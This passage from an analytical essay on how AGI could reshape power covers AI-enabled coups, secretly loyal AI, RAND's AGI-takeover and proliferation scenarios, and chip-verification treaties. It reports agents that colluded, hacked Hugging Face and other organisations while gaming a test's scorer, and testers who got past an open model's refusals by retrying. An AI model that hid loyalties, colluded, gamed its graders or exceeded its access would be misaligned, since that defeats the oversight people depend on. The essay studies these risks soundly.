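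Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a race gives both sides reasons for secrecy. She accepts that China might see an advantage in hiding its progress, and proposes partial measures such as tracking computing power and energy use. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. The early Cold War is also an awkward precedent for hurrying. Submarines, spy satellites, a hotline and eventually treaties did most to calm it after 1962, and all of these took time.

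Kreps offers a remedy for misunderstanding, but the commitment problem can arise without it. If a state learned from an accurate, shared forecast that its chance of winning a war was about to fall from 50 to 20 percent, it would have a better reason to attack than when it was guessing. It would instead need a promise that its rival couldn't break. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help governments make such binding commitments, but it could do so only after the race to build it was over.

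## Could power pass from governments to a small group or to AI systems?

AGI might take power away from governments, because it could end rulers' need for other people's cooperation. Every ruler so far has depended on that cooperation. In March 1920 thousands of armed men occupied Berlin and made the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The elected government fled, but workers across Germany went on strike, officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet plotters who had detained Gorbachev wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

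An officer's refusal to obey does not always stop a government. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Communist Party found other generals who would. But it still needed people willing to obey, and every ruler has had to worry about whether he could find them.

### Soldiers who do not refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the most detailed study of how AI could remove that worry. It concerns AI that nobody has built, which would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and could run robots good enough to replace soldiers.

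Leaders could openly ask for machines that obey them. In one of Forethought's examples, a military hurries to replace its soldiers with robots because a rival is threatening it. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him, since he is the commander-in-chief. The engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority, so the robots will obey some of his illegal orders.

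AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to the one it built, and eventually the company would sell an army a system with a hidden allegiance. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until a chosen moment. Forethought accepts that such deception is still crude, and that an executive could hardly arrange it today without his staff noticing. That safeguard would disappear if AI systems did the staff's work.

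A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves. Companies already use new models for months before releasing them, and if AI research sped up, a few months' advantage could be enormous. Officials or executives with sole access to an AI with superhuman hacking ability could take over an army's robots. Even without robots, they could use it to win elections, find gaps in the constitution and prosecute opponents selectively.

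Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders and each has a 90 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty comply is about 12 percent. If copies of one AI system hold all twenty posts, they will all decide the same way, so the chance is 90 percent. This uniformity can also protect a country, because a system that reliably refuses illegal orders will refuse them in every post.

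Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots would weaken that protection only after armies had bought many of them, though Forethought counters that a few battalions have often been enough for a coup when the rest of the army did not intervene. The more immediate danger is probably that an elected leader uses AI to gradually weaken courts, newspapers and electoral commissions. Even without robots, cheap AI labour would let a government use legal powers that it now lacks the staff to use.

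### Companies with armies

A private company has ruled a large part of the world before. By 1803 the East India Company governed much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Parliament still regulated it. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year the British government took over its territory. Unless someone hacked its robots, an AI company with robot soldiers would not face that kind of mutiny.

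In another of Forethought's examples, an AI company automates its own work, earns enormous sums and builds factories and general-purpose robots across the country. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make swarms of small drones and uses them to seize the capital. The scenario depends on the company inventing years' worth of technology in months, but so many new factories would still be hard to hide. A company's data centres also need land, electricity and permits, and soldiers can enter them.

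Governments might hesitate, though, if they depended on the company. The Pentagon, for example, kept relying on Claude while it was punishing Anthropic. If an army could not fight without one supplier's software, the supplier could win many disputes with the government without owning any drones. Companies are more likely to become rivals to states through this kind of dependence, which would change the international order before overturning it.

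### What might prevent a coup

Forethought thinks that precautions could cut the risk to a very low level if work on them starts now. The main ones are:

- Developers train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty.
- Outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, with access to a model's inner workings and training data.
- Security rules inside AI companies apply to senior executives as well as to everyone else.
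- Armies buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person commands enough machines to take over.
- Governments avoid merging AI development into one national project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

Buying AI systems from several suppliers protects against a plot that uses secretly disloyal systems only if the loyal systems would fight the disloyal ones. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of selling a system with a secret loyalty. If the loyal systems would fight, so that a plotter needs all three, the chance that they are all compromised is about one in 8,000. If one is enough, the chance that at least one is compromised is 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single supplier.

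A robot soldier that refuses illegal orders has to judge which orders are illegal. If a president and a supreme court each claimed the law was on their side, the people who trained the robots would already have decided whom the army obeyed. A robot that can refuse orders is also harder to correct when its judgment is wrong.

Forethought hopes that contracts will help, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a government can penalize a supplier heavily for keeping those terms. Forethought's better argument is that many people would seize power only if the opportunity came to them without effort. A safeguard that a determined president could remove in a year might still stop an opportunist. Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to stage such a coup, so even ambitious leaders have some reason to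 agree on safeguards now.

### A coup in Washington or Beijing

Most coups have little effect beyond the country and its neighbours. A coup in the state leading the world in AGI would give the plotters that lead, and Forethought warns that they might go on to control the rest of the world. That would depend on whether they could use the lead to neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons or outgrow their economies, neither of which would be easy.

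However, a coup would remove some restraints. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union in the 1940s partly because its leaders doubted the public would accept it. A ruler whose soldiers and workers were machines could ignore the public. After a coup there, Japan and Germany would depend on one person's goodwill for their defence. Countries that had bought the leading state's military AI would have a worse problem, because they would have imported any secret loyalties the systems had.

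Rivals would also have to guess who controlled the country's nuclear weapons. In August 1991 the Soviet coup plotters cut Gorbachev off from the communications he needed to authorise a launch, and for three days foreign governments could not be sure who was in charge of the Soviet arsenal. In China, where the army already swears loyalty to the Communist Party, an AI system that obeyed one leader would be less of a break with the law than in the United States. But that leader would no longer need the support of generals and officials, as he does now.

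Plotters might also lose power to their own AI systems. Forethought notes that a coup could succeed with the help of systems that only pretended to be loyal and would later take power from the plotters.

### The AGI Coup

In one of RAND's eight scenarios, AI systems take power without any human plotters. Pavel and colleagues imagine a few companies racing to build AGI with hasty safeguards. The systems take over AI research and become superhuman, and militaries rely on them for more and more critical tasks. More careful companies and governments fall behind. The AI systems coordinate with one another, pursue aims nobody gave them and become so essential that people cannot switch them off, even after noticing something is wrong. A coalition under AGI control becomes the most powerful actor in world politics.

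When the scenario came out in July 2025, there was little real evidence to compare it with. A year later, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took about a week to find out. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

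The damage was modest. The agents reached internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside systems.

Other companies had similar incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Cross also cites a study by the British government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

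In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent doing research had hacked an Australian health data system. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* calls the target a national healthcare database, while Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) describes it as Medicare's statistics reporting service, which sounds less alarming. Carlson also mentions another case in which agents altered a third party's database.

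### RAND's four assumptions

Pavel and colleagues build The AGI Coup on four assumptions, and the incidents of 2026 support some of them much better than others.

They assume first that capable AI systems can come to pursue goals that people did not intend. Their evidence in 2025 was experiments in which AI systems learned the wrong goal during training, and theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous system would seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. The July attack partly fits this pattern. METR and Redwood Research, another American group that studies AI risks, concluded that most of the agents' effort went into convincing the test's automated scorer that they had earned their answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A trivial goal was enough to produce a serious attack, but that goal went no further than the test, whereas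 the scenario requires AI systems with aims that last for years and cover all of society.

The second assumption is that human oversight and technical safeguards will fail to prevent misbehaviour. Pavel and colleagues cite automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's judgment, especially when they are in a hurry or can't easily check it. They also worry about companies' plans to have AI systems supervise more advanced ones, since errors could build up from one generation to the next. OpenAI's oversight failures in 2026 were more ordinary. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, in late May an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

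OpenAI claims, in a report quoted by CyberScoop, that one of its automatic review systems would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If so, better practices could prevent a repeat, though the remedy would be more AI supervising AI.

Third, the systems must collude. Before July 2026 this looked like the most speculative part of the scenario, because researchers had found only hints of collusion in laboratory experiments. Hundreds of agents have since cooperated without permission on a project lasting days, but they all came from one company and had the same test to pass. In the scenario, AI systems from rival companies, some in rival armies, would need a reason to help one another. Pavel and colleagues add that people might hand over authority for the sake of efficiency, so the systems could gain power without colluding.

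The fourth assumption, that the systems can overthrow governments, has the least support. Pavel and colleagues say they do not try to identify how this would happen. RAND took the danger seriously enough to run an exercise on uncontrolled AI agents four times, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. But the exercise begins with agents already out of control, so it can't show how likely they are to get out of control.

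### From a break-in to a government

The agents in the July 2026 incident were trying to pass a test, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face investigator as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a research prototype that the company had never meant to release was mainly responsible.

The agents also ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. To keep running, they would have needed computers that OpenAI couldn't reach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a review of the most capable internal models at four leading companies, concluded that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not protect them from a serious effort to shut them down. The report predates the July attack, and models have improved since.

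A hacker who controls a ministry's computers has the same problem Kapp had in 1920. He can issue orders, but other people have to carry them out. AI systems might pay, deceive or blackmail people into helping them, as human conspirators do, and they could run thousands of such schemes at once. These schemes might do terrible damage to a country without letting the AI systems govern it. AI systems could rule only where machines already did the work of soldiers and officials, or where people were already used to obeying machines. So the fourth assumption depends largely on how much authority people hand over to AI systems beforehand.

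Governments were slow to find out what had happened in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main outside inquiry, was done by three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, with the company's agreement. Fifteen American state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. In Europe, The Next Web points out, the reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A government would therefore probably learn of a much worse incident from the company responsible, after that company had found out itself. This does not mean that OpenAI was a rival to any government.

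### Giving power away slowly

People might also lose power without an attack or a plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because they need those citizens. A state needs workers to tax, and in the United States taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. It needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to shoot at fellow citizens. It also needs clerks and judges to apply its laws, and they can use their discretion.

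AI could replace people in all of these roles, and each replacement might be sensible. AI systems would collect taxes more accurately, answer citizens' questions at any hour and take no bribes. But a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable because they don't need their citizens' money.

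Some researchers expect competition to push governments to hand control to AI systems. A country that kept people in charge of its defence and economic planning might lose ground to one that gave those jobs to faster machines. Companies would face the same pressure and would use their growing wealth to lobby against restrictions on AI.

Such changes could be hard to undo because they would remove the means of reversing them. A finance minister could reject an AI-written budget, but if the ministry had stopped hiring economists ten years earlier, nobody could write another. Strikes would achieve little if nobody needed the workers, and police would have predicted any protest. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer and safer than today but have very little say. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people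 cannot afford the necessities of life.

The international order might look the same from outside even after power had passed to AI systems. Countries would keep their governments and exchange ambassadors, while AI systems decided trade terms and troop movements. A useful test would be whether a government could still reverse an AI decision it disliked without ruining itself.

The comparison with oil states is weaker than it first appears. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Retired people in most democracies do little paid work but still get a great deal from politicians because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people depend on younger people who work and could make trouble, and that no country has yet tried democracy without such workers.

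In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) raises a broader objection. He argues that the scenario includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that makes them better. People in it slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, though in the past people have often organised against changes they feared. He also thinks that what people believe about AI will matter as much as what it does, just as depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail. The greatest upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, might come from people expecting superhuman AI to arrive soon.

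The events of 2026 give Jedlička's argument some support. After the July attack, prosecutors demanded answers and AI companies paused some of their work. But it is much easier to organise against an attack with a specific date, victim and culprit than against a gradual change, such as a ministry no longer replacing its retiring economists. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome either, since the conflicts he expects could be violent and might lead a frightened government to adopt AI surveillance sooner.

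Much depends on how quickly AI systems take over. Most new technologies take decades to spread, and if AGI did too, opponents would have time to organise and governments would have time to notice what they were losing. If AGI arrived suddenly during a military rivalry, leaders could hand important decisions to AI systems within a few years, out of the same fear of falling behind that might otherwise lead them to attack.

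## Could widely available AGI weaken every state at once?

AGI could also weaken governments by reaching too many people. If anyone with suitable hardware could run it, criminals, extremists and reckless companies would all have expert help, and a government would have no single opponent to defeat or bargain with.

### The Wild Frontier

In The Wild Frontier, one of RAND's eight scenarios, Pavel and colleagues imagine that governments lose control of both AGI and the chips it runs on. This could happen if export controls stop working because other producers learn to make advanced chips. A company might also publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or thieves might steal the parameters of a private one. AGI might also turn out to be cheaper and easier to build than people expected.

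The scenario depends on that low cost. In Cold War 2, AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. In The Wild Frontier, small groups catch up with the leaders, and some take risks that the leaders would not, such as training a superintelligence without proper controls. People also give AGI tasks too complicated for anyone to check, and the resulting accidents could damage critical infrastructure. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. If thousands of people ran their own agents, each person would have to notice the problem and want to fix it.

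In an earlier version of the scenario, armed groups and others outside government used AGI to create a "neo-medieval" order. Kings in medieval Europe shared power with nobles, bishops and cities, many of which had their own soldiers. A modern version would overturn the international order because states would no longer be the dominant powers, even if none lost a war.

### Too many emergencies

Pavel and colleagues stress that the United States might face many disruptions at once. Companies might replace workers very quickly while criminals launched sophisticated cyberattacks, political radicals attempted sabotage and hostile states grew more aggressive. A competent government could probably cope with any one of these alone.

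Suppose a government resolves an average of ten emergencies a year, one at a time, and that both their timing and their length vary at random. If *λ* new ones arrive each year, the average number unresolved is

*λ* / (10 − *λ*).

Suppose a government handles emergencies one at a time and can resolve about ten a year. If five arise at random each year, an average of one is unresolved at any given time. If nine arise, the average is nine, and with ten or more the backlog keeps growing. A real government can hire more people and work on several problems at once. But emergencies can also cause one another. For example, an attack on the tax system leaves less money for the police.

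Rapid job losses would strain a government in the same way. Suppose workers pay a quarter of their wages in tax, and unemployed people receive half their old wage. If AI took a tenth of the jobs, the government would lose tax worth 2.5 percent of the old wage bill and pay out another 5 percent in benefits. The total, 7.5 percent of the wage bill, is 30 percent of what the government used to collect from wages. It could recover the money by taxing the companies that profited, if it had the power to tax them.

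Deterrence would also work less well. A government that attacks another has cities and armies to lose, but a group of twenty people has neither.

### Months behind the leaders

Open-weight models already follow the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, fairly closely. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed by four months on average since January. Its researchers counted an open model as level with an earlier leading model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of resampled test results. When they required a higher score outright, the lag was six months. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap has not been closing steadily.

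Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. It found that the best open models in mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A later entry in Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Either the gap had widened again or the two institutes' tests differ.

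The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it warns that outside companies hosting the open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The newsletter Interconnects criticizes testers for using simple standard set-ups instead of the coding tools for which developers train their models. Doubling Epoch's stricter figure would still give a lag of only a year.

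The lag of a few months between closed and open models matters a great deal in a race between great powers, but it gives less protection against an ability that is dangerous in itself. If a closed model could guide a novice through starting an epidemic, an open model might do the same a few months later, and it would be just as dangerous even if closed models had improved further by then. AISI notes that publishing a model is irreversible. Once people have copies, the developer cannot monitor their use, ban a user or withdraw the model, and users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

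The pattern could still break before AGI. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI does not claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. Companies can also stop publishing their models. The Chinese company Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but, according to Epoch's data, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service.

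### What a fixed ability costs

If a model is free to download but costs millions of dollars to run, few small groups will use it. But the cost of any given ability has been falling. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best AI models from a year or less earlier.

Estimates of how quickly the cost falls depend on which models are compared. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore cost about 45 times as much. In the same comparison between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the costs were $15.17 and $6.12, so the Claude model cost only about 2.5 times as much. Both comparisons leave out tasks that either model sometimes failed, which are likely to be harder.

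The price of a whole attempt is even more misleading. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with V4-Pro, but V4-Pro did not get as far. These are advertised prices, and a company may charge less than its costs to win customers. Prices could also rise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

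The first AGI might therefore be too expensive for anyone but a large company or a government. If past trends hold, it would not stay that expensive for long, but even a few years would give governments time to prepare.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most serious fear about small groups is that AI will help them make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which tested part of that fear. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials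 they needed.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. AI still seemed to help a little along the way. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group got that far, and a combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

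So few people finished that the trial would probably have failed to detect even a doubling of the completion rate. Most participants were undergraduates working alone, whereas a serious group might have more time and a trained biologist. The models tested are also out of date. On the other hand, half the participants came from biological fields, the researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory, and the AI companies' safety filters were off. An extremist would rarely have all those advantages.

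AI helps novices far more when the work is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly nine in ten of these novices said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. The study was small, with 57 participants, and used models from 2025.

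The two studies suggest that AI spreads knowledge faster than practical skill. Capable robots or more patient AI coaching could narrow that gap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* already rates models above PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 partly because, in the company's own trials, the model had notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons.

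Even modest help from AI could matter if enough people try to cause an epidemic. If a thousand groups each had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 10 percent. If AI made each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to 13 percent, and at 2.62 times it would reach 23 percent. If AI instead encouraged ten times as many groups to try, it would reach 63 percent. The laboratory trial could not measure whether AI leads more people to try, because the researchers recruited all the participants.

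### Defenders have the same tools

Governments, companies and hospitals would also have AGI. During OpenAI's breach in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

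The evidence on software favours the critic when defenders are slow. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. But the remedy is to deliver fixes faster, and AI can help. Defenders with access to the best closed models can also use the months before open models catch up to strengthen their defences.

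Biological attacks are harder to defend against than hacking. In 2020 the first widely authorised covid vaccines came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but still longer than AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking. AGI might shorten the research, but factories would still have to make the doses and people would have to agree to take them.

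One reason to doubt that small groups could overwhelm strong states is that those states have far more computing power. A gang might run a few copies of a stolen AGI, while a government could run millions to search for software flaws, trace payments and watch for unusual disease outbreaks. That advantage matters less when one successful attack is enough, as it might be with a virus. Many governments outside the United States and China also lack it, because they have hardly any computing clusters of their own.

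### The nuclear powers that never appeared

Pavel and colleagues compare The Wild Frontier with American fears of nuclear proliferation in the 1960s, especially after China's first test in 1964. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. By the end of the 1970s six countries had tested a nuclear weapon and Israel had probably built some. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

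Kennedy's warning was wrong partly because governments acted on it. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. Other countries, such as Sweden, decided they were safer without the bomb. The failed forecast shows that people can stop proliferation, but not that it would have stopped by itself.

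Nuclear weapons are also easier to control than software. They require enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually has to be produced in large plants that spies can find. Advanced chips are similar because few factories can make them, so the comparison is encouraging as long as AGI needs a great many chips. But anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can make another for almost nothing. The 1960s forecasts also concerned states, which have territory to defend and can usually be deterred.

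Hacking is a closer precedent, which Pavel and colleagues also use. Criminals and governments around the world have been able to damage foreign computer networks for decades, and no state has fallen as a result. But until recently the best attacks required rare expertise, which AI is making common.

### Which states would be hit first

Widely available AGI would probably harm the weakest states first. By 2024 gangs controlled most of Haiti's capital, and armed groups hold large areas of Mali and Somalia. A government that cannot police its territory would gain little from AGI, while the groups fighting it could use AGI to plan attacks, make drones and raise money abroad.

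Small countries with working governments would also be vulnerable if they relied on computers and had few people who could secure them. In 2022 the ransomware gang Conti shut down tax and customs systems in Costa Rica, and the new president declared a national emergency. Costa Rica recovered with foreign help. In The Wild Frontier, many countries might need that help in the same month, and the countries that usually provide it would have their own emergencies.

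Job losses would hit a different group of countries. The Philippines has well over a million people working in call centres and other office services for foreign companies, and India has several million in software and related services. AI could do much of this work early on. The profits would go largely to AI companies in the United States or China, where the Philippine and Indian governments would find them hard to tax.

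The United States would have more enemies than most countries and more networks to protect, but also more money, chips and experts. China has similar resources and tighter control over its population. Widely available AGI might leave both governments less secure than they are now but further ahead of other countries, as weaker governments came to them for protection.

A nuclear-armed state could upset that outcome. Pakistan has around 170 warheads and has fought armed groups on its own territory for two decades. If its government lost control of part of the country, India, China and the United States would each have to decide within days whether to secure the weapons, without being sure what the other two would do.

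## Could AGI development be halted, and what order would that leave?

Governments might decide that nobody should build AGI if they feared what other governments or gangs would do with it. A halt could prevent the other upheavals, but only if it lasted and covered every country able to build AGI. Whoever enforced it would have powers that no international body has today.

### The Corked Bottle

In this RAND scenario, an AI system malfunctions and damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into their data centres. The United States and China both sign but secretly keep funding powerful AI, though the treaty slows them down a great deal. Because inspections are patchy, each government watches for indirect signs that the other is cheating, such as a scientific breakthrough or a sudden jump in growth. Each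 also explores military uses for AGI but struggles to test the systems well enough to rely on them.

Pavel and colleagues assume the accident happens before AGI spreads, and that AGI remains so expensive that only a few states or companies can build it. The treaty therefore keeps AGI away from armed groups. It does not end the rivalry, and either great power might openly break the treaty once it saw a military advantage in doing so.

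The scenario may be too optimistic about what governments would agree to after an accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that obliges them to warn one another of nuclear accidents, but they did not agree to stop building reactors.

### Who would enforce it

A lasting halt needs someone with the authority to inspect data centres, punish violations and decide who may build what. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its Executive Council disable AI chips remotely if inspectors could not verify that the owner was obeying the rules. Where monitoring was not good enough, the owner would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

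If Washington and Beijing controlled the council, countries that relied on those chips, such as India and France, would be less able to defy them than they are today. By that measure, a successful halt could overturn the international order without anyone building AGI.

Governments have turned down an arrangement like this before. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, with no veto to protect a state that broke the rules. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

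The Non-Proliferation Treaty that eventually followed has survived even though four nuclear-armed states are outside it. A treaty to halt AGI would be more vulnerable to a holdout if one AGI were enough to cause the disaster that the treaty was meant to prevent. Its members would have to buy off any country that refused to join, cut off its supply of chips or, in the worst case, bomb its data centres.

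### Counting chips and watching training runs

Most proposals rely on controlling chips, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, starts from a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to account for all computing power above it. The survey covers only the methods' technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

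Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, and each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A run at the limit takes about 11.6 million chip-days. A company with 100,000 chips would need about 116 days, while a group with 1,000 chips would need almost 32 years, so inspectors could ignore the small group at first. But if better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, after three years the small group would need only about 14 months to train a model as capable as one trained at the original limit. The treaty would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, or restrict research into better methods, which needs far less equipment and is much easier to hide.

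Inspectors would also have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary commercial computing. They could measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic, since thousands of chips training one model exchange data constantly. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could answer customers' questions but they could not easily train a large model together. These methods are becoming less reliable because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and learn from the results. To an outside monitor, these attempts look much like serving customers.

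### Hardware that proves what it was used for

A more ambitious idea is to build verification into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a small extra processor that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, for instance that it had not been used in a large training run. In a stricter version, the processor would block work that broke the agreed rules.

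Rival governments would have to trust the device. Many experts suspect that the American National Security Agency secretly weakened at least one encryption standard, and China would fear similar tampering with the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides design it together, or that each chip carry two processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the chip as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

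Aarne and Petrie would also send inspectors from each bloc to the factories and have testers examine a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a cheat slipped in *n* compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of catching at least one compromised device is 63 percent if there are 1,000 of them and 95 percent if there are 3,000. Someone planning a forbidden training run would need many compromised devices and would probably be caught. But stealing a finished model might take only one, and the sample would miss it 999 times in 1,000. Aarne and Petrie rely on other precautions, such as cameras and sealed packaging, to make that single device harder to produce.

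Such inspections would be awkward in Taiwan's chip factories, because Beijing claims the island as its territory and objects when Taiwan takes part in treaties as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency's work there is a partial precedent, since it still inspects nuclear material in Taiwan under an arrangement that includes the United States. But Aarne and Petrie's scheme would put a Chinese representative inside the factories that Taiwan regards as part of its protection.

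These devices could not help with a treaty signed in a hurry after an accident. Millions of chips without them are already in use, and governments would have to register or retire those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists methods that will be ready in time only if research starts early. It also warns that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that highly capable AI cannot defeat. A state that cheated successfully would have more capable AI to help it hide further violations.

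### Where the comparison with nuclear inspection fails

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and leave cameras running in plants, and a data-centre inspector could do much the same with chips. But nuclear inspectors have one great advantage, because nuclear work leaves physical traces. A cloth wiped across a surface in a uranium plant can pick up particles that show how far the uranium was enriched. A chip keeps no such trace of its past calculations unless someone has added a device to record them.

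Even with that advantage, inspectors have missed secret programmes. Before 1991, Iraq worked on nuclear weapons at Tuwaitha in buildings it did not show to inspectors, although the IAEA visited the site regularly.

Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology is specialized and its facilities are visible, whereas the AI that plans a company's deliveries may be nearly identical to the AI that plans an army's. To check compliance, inspectors would have to look closely enough to learn military and commercial secrets, and few governments would allow that.

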